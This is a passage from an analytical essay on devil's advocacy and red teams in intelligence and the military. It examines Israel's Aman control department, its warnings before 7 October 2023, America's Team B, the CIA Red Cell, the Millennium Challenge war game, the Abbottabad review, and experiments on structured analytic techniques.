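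When nobody disagrees, a leader cannot create a sincere dissenter by giving an order. Nemeth told Schlitz that the closest substitute she knew of was used at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After the staff choose a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this makes the writers notice the drawbacks for themselves. Her evidence is one firm's practice, not an experiment, but the idea would be easy to try in the border case. The president could assign the memo to some of the defence ministry's analysts, who already have the photographs of the minefields.

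## What has Israel's devil's advocate office achieved since 1973?

Israel's military intelligence service has employed full-time devil's advocates for about fifty years. Their office, the control department, was set up after the 1973 war, which the service had judged unlikely. Its best-known warnings came shortly before Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Participants in laboratory experiments usually meet an assigned critic once, but Israeli generals and ministers have received papers from this office for decades, so the case shows how well devil's advocacy works as a permanent job.

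### The war that military intelligence thought unlikely

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel eventually won, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. The army did not get the warning it had counted on to call up its reserves in time.

Israel had plenty of information before the 1973 war. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir weeks earlier, Egyptian and Syrian troops had massed along the borders, and Soviet advisers' families were leaving Syria. Analysts at the Directorate of Military Intelligence, known as Aman, interpreted these signs through an assumption Israelis later called "the conception". They believed Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Egypt did not have those weapons, so war seemed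 unlikely.

This reasoning assumed that Egypt wanted to reconquer a large part of the Sinai desert. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided on a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and so start a political process to recover the rest. He could do this with the weapons he had. Aman was right about what Egypt lacked, but Egypt no longer needed it to attack.

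Other agencies had little chance to correct the mistake. Zamir (2016), who headed the Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, in 1973, recalls in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau* that Aman had sole charge of the national assessment. He writes that the defence minister's main forum excluded anyone with a different assessment, including the Mossad, and that important reports reached the country's leaders only with Aman's interpretation attached. The prime minister had no intelligence staff of her own to check them. Zamir has a stake in this account because he had passed on a correct warning that went unheeded, but the official inquiry also blamed Aman's dominance.

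### What the Agranat Commission changed

Meir's government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists its main proposals for the structure of intelligence:

- The prime minister should have an intelligence adviser from outside the military.
- The foreign ministry should have a stronger research unit and take charge of political analysis.
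- Aman should concentrate on military questions.
- The Mossad should have its own analysts.

Roll points out that another commission had called in 1963 for an adviser and a stronger foreign ministry unit, with little effect. The Agranat Commission also wanted a mechanism for critical thinking inside Aman, which led to the control department. Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft* that American intelligence agencies began experimenting with devil's advocacy after the 1973 war.

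Some of the other reforms happened too. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the army's regional commands began writing analyses that competed with Aman's, and the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) set up analysis departments. But JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight* judges that the new branches changed little in practice, because Aman remained by far the biggest organisation and had most of the satellites and cyber systems. Zamir calls the result "pluralism on paper" because the agencies exchange assessments but do not debate them together.

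The post of intelligence adviser never became established. Kuperwasser writes that the three agencies opposed the idea and made it known that they would isolate anyone who took the job, while prime ministers did not want a go-between. Zamir, whose memoir Roll cites, also blamed politics. He wrote that two senior ministers did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much authority over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel.

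Most reforms that would have taken power from Aman failed or stayed small. The control department took no power from Aman, because its critics worked for Aman's own chief. That probably helped the department survive, but it also meant that Aman decided how many critics it would have and how senior they would be.

### How the control department works

The department is better known as Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". One of its two main tasks, Kuperwasser explains, is to regularly criticise the work of Aman's analysts and write papers against their conclusions. The other is to choose its own subjects, looking for radical changes for the worse that the defence establishment does not expect. In the border case, it would argue against the defence ministry's claim that the neighbour was bluffing, and might write an unrequested paper on what would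 happen if the ally's government collapsed.

The office's papers go directly to the office of Aman's director and to all major decision-makers, so the analysts it criticises cannot block them. Kuperwasser describes its staff as very experienced and says that the analysts think highly of them. He had run Aman's research division until 2006, so he had received the office's criticism himself, but he was also defending the system he had served. However, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a history of the office by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023), says that many people doubt the office's value, including heads of intelligence research bodies.

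The head of the department does not seem to have a high rank. The most senior of the former heads and staff whom Sternberg and colleagues thank by name are two colonels. By comparison, Kuperwasser's successor at the research division was a brigadier general, and a major general runs Aman. The department had also shrunk to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024).

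Sources differ on whether the department is civilian or military. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the 2023 history by Kobi Michael, says that Tamir Hayman, a former chief of Aman, made it a civilian body. News reports from 2023 call it an army unit and its head an officer. Both could be true if civilians staff a department that the army still runs. Either way, the department depends on the goodwill of the chief of Aman. Sternberg and colleagues found that it was most effective when the chief trusted its head.

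The control department has so few people that its access to raw intelligence is limited partly by time. INSS reports that the volume of digital information has widened the gap between what Aman collects and what the department can read. The department must also choose between covering many subjects, which makes its work look superficial to specialists, and knowing a few well. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a balance between the two.

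Vague estimates are another difficulty. Sternberg and colleagues complain that analysts often mix several arguments together or do not make clear how firmly they hold a view. Suppose analysts write that Hamas wants quiet at this stage, although escalation is possible. A critic who predicts escalation has not contradicted them, and they can say afterwards that they had covered both possibilities. The devil's advocate office may therefore have to get analysts to commit to a clear position before it can disagree with them.

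Its relations with those colleagues suffer too. The founders wanted the department to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", which is hard to do for years to people whose cooperation it needs. Sternberg and colleagues suggest combining confrontation with conversation, so that analysts do not take the criticism personally. This would make the job more bearable, but it might also make the criticism milder.

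Aman also has a channel for sincere dissent. Any analyst may write a "different opinion" memo against their department's conclusions, and Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise those who do. Yet analysts seldom write one, and he suggests this may be because the official estimate already includes their views. They may also doubt that speaking up would change anything, as participants did in Reitzig and Maciejovsky's laboratory study.

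### A mixed record

The department has sometimes disagreed with the main assessment. In early 2000 Prime Minister Ehud Barak was preparing to withdraw Israeli troops from southern Lebanon. The Algemeiner's *The Negative Repercussions of the IDF's Flight From South Lebanon in May 2000* (2020) draws on a book by Amos Gilboa, a reserve brigadier general who had studied the decision in secret for the intelligence community. Aman's analysts thought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, might seriously threaten northern Israel after a withdrawal. The control department issued a counter-analysis.

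It is hard to say who was right about the withdrawal. The border was fairly quiet for six years afterward, but in 2006 Hezbollah fired thousands of rockets into northern Israel during a war. The pessimists would have looked wrong in 2005 and right a year later.

The disagreement may not have mattered much to the decision. According to Gilboa, Aman was not part of the prime minister's planning group. Ynet quotes a letter of 27 February 2000 in which the office of Aman's chief complained that nobody had asked Aman for a focused assessment before the government discussed the withdrawal. An internal critic can improve an intelligence service's estimates, but this does not help a leader who decides without consulting them.

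The office's clearest success on record is a correct assessment that the navy did not act on. The devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles. During the 2006 war, Hezbollah hit an Israeli warship off the Lebanese coast with a missile. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security* explains that the ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon.

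In 2008 the department's head said that its contrary assessments seldom turned out to be right. An office that must oppose even sound estimates will usually be wrong, so this record is not strong evidence of poor work. But it does give busy readers a reason to set the next paper aside.

Sternberg and colleagues ask whether the department should be judged by counting its correct and incorrect calls. They conclude that its success lies in encouraging competition over how to interpret the evidence, which pushes analysts to sharpen their work and admit their assumptions. This is a reasonable aim but a very easy standard to meet, because an office could encourage competition for decades without changing any important judgment. A better test would be to count how often analysts revised an estimate after the department criticised it, and to check whether the revised version was more accurate.

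The Leiden article, which covers the years before the department's biggest test, concludes that groupthink, organisational obstacles and clashing egos remain but that the department partly contains them.

### Four warnings in September 2023

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a new conception. They believed that Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, cared most about staying in power there and would not risk a war. Roll writes that Israel's political leaders were to a considerable extent the source of this view and had built much of their Palestinian policy on it.

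The head of the control department challenged the assumption four times. The account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the details:

| Date | What he did | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Sent a written note | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
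| 26 September | Sent a second note | The same |
| 26 September | Spoke at Aman's annual strategic assessment session | Those at the session |
| 27 September | Spoke at a weekly debate | The chief of Aman |

These four warnings all came within one week, the last of them ten days before the attack, though Channel 12 described them as four warnings in the three weeks before it.

The officer's main claim was that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel. He argued that Hamas saw the strategic situation turning against it, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. This directly challenged the prevailing view, and he was right that Hamas did not want to keep things quiet.

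But he did not forecast the attack that came. In the reported account, he gave no date and did not mention an invasion, the capture of army bases or mass hostage-taking. A "confrontation" could have meant several days of rocket fire and air strikes, as in earlier rounds of fighting. A minister who believed him might have prepared air defences and still left the border fence thinly guarded.

Later accounts have made the warning sound more exact. The Cipher Brief, for example, says the officer wrote that Hamas would soon attack Israel. That is close to what he reports having written, but readers now will naturally think of the 7 October attack.

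Others had more specific evidence. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a cross-border assault, code-named "Jericho Wall", which military officials dismissed as "aspirational". Soldiers watching the border reported training that fitted such an attack. IDA, an American defence research centre, quotes an email that a sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's electronic surveillance unit, sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack, saying that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings by saying that it sounded "imaginary".

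The control department had an argument for why Hamas might act soon, and the sergeant had evidence of how it would act. Combined, the argument and the evidence would have made a much stronger case than either made alone. This resembles a hidden profile, except that some of the people who held the facts were trying hard to share them.

Hamas attacked on 7 October, and more than 1,200 people died. The Cipher Brief says that senior officials had ignored both of the control department's papers. The army's internal review, which Roll summarises, found that information contradicting the main assessment was available even in the last few hours before the attack, but that officers did not use it to question their assumptions.

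### Why did the warnings change nothing?

The head of the control department had the access that devil's advocates usually lack. By his own account, his notes went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government, and he made his case in front of the chief of Aman. One explanation is still that his department had too little authority. He was probably junior to many of his readers, had a handful of staff and could not order anyone to move troops or collect more intelligence. More rank might have earned him more attention.

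He could not require anyone to answer him. George's list of malfunctions includes objections that nobody investigates. In September 2023, it would have been useful to give several analysts two days to compare the officer's argument with the Hamas plan and the sergeant's reports. Being unsure whether the officer was right would have been enough reason to order that comparison.

The officer's readers may have grown used to contrary papers. His department's job includes writing about dangers that the defence establishment considers unlikely, so readers could not easily tell whether a paper was a routine exercise or a sincere warning. They may therefore have discounted his paper, as Nemeth's findings would predict. His letter suggests that he meant what he wrote, but his readers may not have realised this because of his job.

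The problem cannot have been only that readers discounted assigned dissent, because senior officers also dismissed the sergeant's warnings. The sergeant sincerely disagreed, had concrete evidence and had no duty to dissent. Rank may have counted against the sergeant, as The Cipher Brief argues it did against other junior soldiers and against women. It reports that a superior threatened one of the border watchers with a court martial for talking "nonsense" about an attack.

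The weakness of the evidence explains more. The officer argued from Hamas's motives, and a reader could reasonably reply that Hamas had disliked Saudi–Israeli talks for some time without going to war over them. But Israel had weak evidence partly because its leaders were sure that Hamas was not a threat and so looked for fewer signs of one. The lack of signs then seemed to support their belief. Roll reports that in May 2023 the intelligence officer of the army's southern command warned that Unit 8200 was making too little effort to collect intelligence on Gaza, and nobody fixed the problem. The attack came on a Saturday morning, and according to The Cipher Brief, the unit had stopped collecting there at night and at weekends.

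The most convincing explanation is therefore that the decision-makers shared the assumption. It explains why little intelligence was collected, why the invasion plan was dismissed, and why both assigned and sincere dissent failed. Aman's chiefs had also said publicly, months before the attack, that Hamas's leader in Gaza wanted quiet. That would have made the estimate harder to reopen, a problem George feared would arise when a custodian defends policies in public.

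The failure of 2023 also differed from the one in 1973 in a way that raises doubts about the Agranat reforms. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside Aman had warned of war in 1973 and its chief had ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Aman shared responsibility for analysis of Gaza with the Shin Bet, which also missed the signs. According to INSS, attempts to set up control departments in the Shin Bet and the Mossad, and one for the whole intelligence community, had failed.

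A devil's advocate is supposed to help most when everyone agrees, so it is fair to count 2023 as a failure of the arrangement. But the department's judgment did not fail. Its head doubted the right assumption at the right time and told the right people, which is a good performance for an office of a few people.

### Inquiries and proposals up to the end of 2026

The chief of Aman stepped down in August 2024. The army published part of its review in February 2025, and the Shin Bet published part of its own in March. In July 2026 Roni Numa, a reserve major general, spoke publicly about a further army investigation into the Jericho Wall plan, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Numa said that Hamas's plans had been at the army's doorstep for nearly a decade. He was shocked that some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood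 Arabic and the speakers' culture.

The Agranat Commission published findings within a year of the 1973 war, but an independent national inquiry into the October 7 attack has taken much longer. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was in office during the attack, opposed a state commission and wanted politicians to appoint the members of any inquiry. His coalition's bill for a six-member committee passed its first reading in July (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

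The parliament elected on 27 October 2026 took up the opposite proposal. On 25 November it voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a five-member state commission. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill needed three more readings. The commission would have to publish an interim report within a year of its establishment being announced, so its findings are unlikely before late 2027.

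Sternberg and colleagues raise the possibility of moving the control department to the national level and giving it a basis in law. Its head would then no longer depend on the chief of Aman, and a law could also require recipients to answer the department's papers. But a department under the prime minister would need the prime minister's trust, and in 2023 the political leadership believed in the conception at least as firmly as Aman did.

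Zamir's 2016 proposal comes closer to multiple advocacy. He wanted a "Pluralistic Desk" of seven or eight senior people in the prime minister's office, drawn from the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the foreign ministry but no longer subordinate to them. They would see the important reports, debate them together, and give the prime minister both the agreed assessment and the reservations about it. Such a group could have compared the control department's argument with the sergeant's evidence. It would have the same weakness as George's custodian, since the prime minister would appoint its director and could ignore the group.

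The Cipher Brief favours training every analyst to question assumptions over relying on a few designated contrarians. It would also let junior staff write directly to senior leaders without fear of punishment. Sternberg and colleagues disagree with the first proposal, arguing that people are too protective of their own ideas to criticise them reliably. Both proposals have merit, but the second would need to do more than permit junior staff to write, because Aman's analysts already had that permission and seldom used it.

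Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel whose views Roll discusses, argues more radically that Israel should depend less on strategic warning and make sure it can defeat an enemy even when warning fails. Roll thinks it is too early to give up on strategic intelligence. Shai's advice is sensible for a border a few kilometres from people's homes, however good the analysts are. In 2023, a stronger guard at the fence would have saved lives even if nobody had believed the devil's advocate.

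A state commission could question the people who received the notes of 21 and 26 September, which none of these proposals can do. If the recipients never read the notes, the control department needs a better way to reach them. If they read the notes as routine, the department may need to label its worst-case exercises differently from its sincere warnings. If they read the notes carefully and still disagreed, changing the department would probably not have helped.

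## What did American intelligence and military red teams achieve?

The 1973 war surprised American intelligence as well as Israel's. On the day it began, the CIA judged in a bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. Israel responded by creating a permanent devil's advocate office. American officials discussed the same idea for more than a year, then dropped it. Over the following decades they tried outside panels, small contrarian units, war games and a legal requirement to consider alternatives.

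### Colby's challenge mechanism

William Colby had been director of central intelligence for about a month when the Yom Kippur War broke out in October 1973. He told Henry Kissinger that autumn that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus, and his staff began testing one. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought an advocate would help most with estimates that the agencies had approved unanimously year after year.

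Colby's staff then interviewed the managers who would have to work under such a system, and most of them disliked it. Some thought it artificial because everyone would know that the advocate was playing a role, and they argued that the role would push him towards increasingly extreme positions. Others worried about confusing readers. One officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies had no reason to believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of the main estimates, complained in a memo called "Devilish Advocacy" that the proposal seemed to assume majorities were always wrong.

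The first objection matches what Nemeth later found in experiments, that people discounted a critic they knew was acting on instructions. Carver's objection is weaker, because an advocate who is usually wrong may still be worth having if they are right about a war. Carver partly accepted this, agreeing that near-unanimous papers needed special care when an error could be disastrous.

The staff's study, finished in November 1974, listed options ranging from an occasional outside critic to a new office as large as Carver's. It also found that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real impact. The advocate would have criticised these managers' work, so their preference is unsurprising, and only Colby could have overruled them.

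In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise proposal under which Carver would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate, but normally only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio, who reconstructed the episode from declassified files, found no record that Colby ever accepted or rejected it.

### Three B Teams

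A more famous experiment was proposed by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders. In August 1975 the board complained that official estimates were underrating Soviet nuclear forces and called for a "competitive analysis". Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

The board had some reason to complain. In 1964 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Both figures come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by Raymond Garthoff, a former official. The estimators had corrected their count by the early 1970s, but they still disagreed about what the missiles were for.

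"Team B" was three groups, though people usually speak of it as one. All three received the same secret evidence as the government's own analysts, who became "Team A". One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another air defences, and the third Soviet objectives. The two technical teams worked quietly. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), they had a real exchange with the official analysts and made a constructive contribution. It probably helped that both sides were arguing about physical quantities, which new evidence could settle.

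The third team, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined what Soviet leaders wanted, which could not be measured with instruments. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Graham among those present. Graham had wanted to institutionalise devil's advocates two years earlier.

The Senate committee gave several reasons why this exercise went badly. The team's members represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, so the result was predictable. They spent much of their effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate authorities. Someone also leaked the team's conclusions to the press. The CIA deplored these "selective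 leaks" in a letter it sent out with the 1976 estimate, but the committee could not establish who was responsible.

Three senators on the committee added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team set up to find out why past estimates had been wrong should naturally consist of people who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop thought no one could judge the quality of the two arguments without asking which was correct, a question the committee had deliberately avoided.

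Moynihan had a point, since a team of critics is supposed to be one-sided. The problem was having only one such team on Soviet objectives. Under multiple advocacy, another group would have argued that the Soviet Union was weaker or more cautious than in the official estimate. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

Wallop's question now has a fairly clear answer. Garthoff finds that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, and always in the direction of exaggerating the danger:

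| Subject | What Team B expected or feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | About 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against ballistic missiles | The Soviet Union would deploy one | It did not |
| SS-20 medium-range missiles | Possible conversion to intercontinental range | No conversions |
| Military spending | A continuing build-up at a growing pace | Soviet leaders had just slowed its growth, and kept it slow for nine years |

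Garthoff had taken part in the arms control talks that members of Team B distrusted, so he was not neutral, but the bomber count does not depend on his politics. The team still has defenders. A senior intelligence official recommended Commentary's *Team B, The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986) to colleagues as fascinating reading about their own process. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some faults Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American assessments. Both sides may be right, because Team B could have identified real faults in how assessments were made and still produced worse forecasts.

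The exercise on missile accuracy was less successful than the committee's praise suggests. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) checks the American figures against Soviet archives. Before 1976, American agencies put the radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After Team B's challenge, they generally used about 400 metres, which was further from the true figure of 650 to 700 metres.

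If a warhead destroys any missile silo within 300 metres of where it lands, and misses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a radius of 470 metres gives each warhead about a 25% chance of destroying its target, 400 metres gives 32%, and 675 metres gives 13%. The revision therefore moved the estimate further from the truth. It is uncertain how much Team B contributed to this. Podvig links the change to Team B's challenge, while Garthoff thinks that such revisions came from new evidence and that Team B had little direct effect on the estimates.

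### From a review panel to a legal duty

In 1977 the CIA's analysts were given a Senior Review Panel, whose first members were an ambassador, a retired general and an academic. Members were to criticise important papers as devil's advocates and suggest other conclusions. In 1982 the panel considered whether devil's advocacy should be used more systematically. It judged that the technique had a mixed record but substantial potential value, and recommended trying it on one or two subjects, although Graham's staff had already run similar trials in 1974.

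A permanent unit came only after another disaster, the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days later, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally. Its memos were meant to provoke thought, not to give the agency's judgment. A March 2003 memo about offering Saddam Hussein exile is numbered 107. If the Red Cell numbered its reports in order, it was writing about six a month.

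The Red Cell had existed for a year when the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, in October 2002, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A unit that chooses its own subjects can write a great deal without testing the estimate that most needs it. Wilson's 1975 plan, though cautious, would have assigned the devil's advocate to particular important papers.

After the Iraq failure, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It required the new director of national intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies carried out "alternative analysis", which the act equates with red-team analysis. A presidential commission on the Iraq failure said in 2005 that contrarian groups "must be licensed to be troublesome". It faulted Team B for only taking a harder line and wanted such groups to do more. In 2007 the director issued analytic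 standards that called for alternative analysis "where appropriate". The 2004 act has a similar qualification, so in practice managers still largely decide when a challenge is needed.

### Millennium Challenge

Military red teams can test a plan by playing the enemy in a war game. In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game to test new ideas about fast, closely networked forces. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some at computers and others in live exercises. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red force, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, who headed the Joint Forces Command, said beforehand that Red was free to win.

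The American side, called Blue, sent Red an ultimatum effectively demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them. Then he launched many cruise missiles at the fleet, followed by small boats, some on suicide missions. By the usual count, the simulated attack sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

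The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. They made Red expose some of its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. When Van Riper found that the controllers were countermanding his orders, he stopped commanding Red. His criticisms reached the press in August.

Restarting the game was reasonable because the live units were available for only a few weeks, and thousands of soldiers would have learned nothing if the exercise had ended in its first days. Defenders have also argued that the computer models made Red's attack look more effective than it would have been. But once the controllers restricted what Red could do, Blue's later victory was not evidence that the new ideas worked. The command conceded in its final report that the limits on Red had grown until the outcome was scripted. Kernan still called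 the experiment a success.

The organisers had combined a training exercise with an experiment. Blue had to reach the later stages for everyone to get some practice, but an experiment had to allow Red to stop it from getting there. The organisers could have separated the training from the experiment at little extra cost by running an unscripted contest on computers several times before the live units arrived. American fighter pilots have a simpler arrangement, regularly flying mock combat against units that imitate foreign air forces. Each fight is short, so after a defeat they need only fly again.

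### The Army's school for red teams

The Army later trained officers for this work at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to the U.S. Army (2014), the school opened in 2006 to help students escape the influence of Western military thought. Coffee or Die Magazine, which covers military affairs, dates the school to 2004 and attributes its creation to a Pentagon finding that groupthink and fixed ideas were slowing commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan.

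The full course lasted 18 weeks. According to the school's own page (UFMCS), it covered non-Western theory, world religions and critical thinking, included a week of practical work, and was mainly for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. The CIA put its contrarians in a separate unit, the Red Cell, while the Army sent its graduates back to ordinary staffs, where they would know the plan and its authors.

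In the autumn of 2020, Coffee or Die reported that the Army was moving the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities. The Pentagon was turning from guerrilla wars to possible conflicts with Russia and China. That autumn it awarded up to $20 million a year, eight times the school's budget, for university research on hypersonic weapons.

Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer, called the closure shortsighted. Bryce Hoffman, the school's first civilian graduate, who later wrote a book on red teaming, called it unfortunate. They were probably right. The closure saved very little, and in a war with China the Army would seem to need officers who can think like the Chinese army at least as much as it needed people who understood insurgents in the old wars. But their case rested on the school's reputation. The Army would have found the school much harder to close if it had compared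 plans from staffs with and without the school's graduates.

### Was bin Laden at Abbottabad?

In August 2010 the CIA followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The people inside burned their rubbish and had no telephone or internet line. A tall man walked in the courtyard but never left the compound. Analysts suspected he was Osama bin Laden, but they had no clear picture of his face.

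President Obama's advisers gave him very different odds that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The CIA's lead analyst was about 95% sure. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than this one.

In late April 2011 Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a few analysts who were new to the case review it over about two days. He reportedly argued for the review partly so that no later inquiry could accuse the government of skipping it. The group considered other explanations, such as that the man was a different fugitive or that bin Laden had already left. They found none more likely than bin Laden's presence. Obama later recalled that Leiter's team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 40% to 60%, while the CIA put it at 60%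 to 80%. Obama told his advisers that the odds were about fifty-fifty and approved the raid. On 2 May, Pakistani time, American commandos found bin Laden there and killed him.

Bin Laden's presence is weak evidence that the lead analyst's estimate was better than the red team's. If the intelligence justified a probability of 50%, he would still have been there in half of such cases. His presence favours an estimate of 95% over one of 50% by a ratio of only 1.9 to 1.

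The red team, a few people working for one weekend, had no new facts about the compound, so Obama mainly learned from its lower figure how much the answer depended on who was judging the evidence. That mattered only if it could change his decision. If he thought the raid was worth its risks at any chance above one in three, both the CIA's range and the red team's supported it. If he had needed 70%, the red team's estimate would have been a strong reason to wait. He learned that his decision did not depend on accepting the CIA's more confident view, which was useful to know before sending helicopters into another country.

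### Tests of structured techniques

Devil's advocacy and Team A/Team B debates now belong to a larger family called structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods for exposing assumptions and reducing bias. American agencies began promoting them heavily after the Iraq failure. Artner and colleagues looked for explicit signs of them in published intelligence:

| Sample | Products reviewed | Used a structured technique |
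|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

That makes 18 of 63, or 29%, about ten years after the 2004 act. Analysts may have used some techniques without mentioning them, though most of the CIA papers included a note on methods. Artner and colleagues judged that the papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible futures, while the others tended to be based on the assumption that present trends would continue. But the reviewers knew which papers had used the techniques, and they did not check which papers' forecasts came true.

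Earlier experiments had mixed results. Artner and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, a method called analysis of competing hypotheses reduced participants' bias towards what they already believed, but only among those with no professional background in intelligence.

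Analysts using that method draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They mark how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 to +2, then add up only the negative marks and choose the explanation whose total is closest to zero. If one explanation scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, they choose the second, even though most of the evidence supports the first.

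A later experiment tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, first took their agency's course in the method and then had to use it. The other half worked as they liked. All of them judged how likely a detained man was to belong to each of four tribes, given the size of the tribes and 12 facts about him.

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% among the analysts who worked as they liked and 177% among those using the method. The average error was 21 percentage points without the method and 26 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

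Simple arithmetic helped far more. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four figures to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. When they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, it fell by 61%. Groups of two or three analysts were enough to get most of the gain from averaging. An agency could get much of this benefit by asking three analysts separately and combining their answers.

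The tribe problem included exact numbers, which real intelligence seldom does. The analysts also worked alone, so the experiment did not test organised dissent. A systematic review that covered devil's advocacy found that conflict tends to improve analysis. An accompanying experiment with 21 graduate students supported the review's other conclusions but not that one.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as good analysis. In his 2025 article *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle describes three tests that agencies have used: whether the work met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds all three imperfect. The Abbottabad review probably met professional standards, but a single outcome can't establish whether it was accurate. It also may not have affected Obama's decision, since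 he might well have ordered the raid without it.

In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson thinks the techniques are valuable mainly because they make analysts' reasoning better, more transparent and easier to defend, even if the gain in accuracy is modest. They also leave a record that reviewers can check later. He points to the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no forecast is commonly the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. At Abbottabad, the lead analyst's 95% scores 0.0025 and a red-team estimate of 50% scores 0.25. One pair of scores means very little, but an agency that recorded its devil's advocate's probability beside the official one on a hundred estimates could see which of them came closer, and on what kinds of question.

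## How does organised dissent turn into ritual?

Dissent has become a ritual when people raise and record objections but no objection could change the decision. A leader who listens to a good argument and rejects it has not gone through a ritual, because a better argument might have changed the decision.

Organised dissent can become a ritual when a leader asks for it after committing to a decision. Suppose a president publicly promises an ally 5,000 soldiers on Tuesday and asks the legal adviser to argue against the plan on Wednesday. The president will send the soldiers however well the adviser argues, because the promise has already been made.

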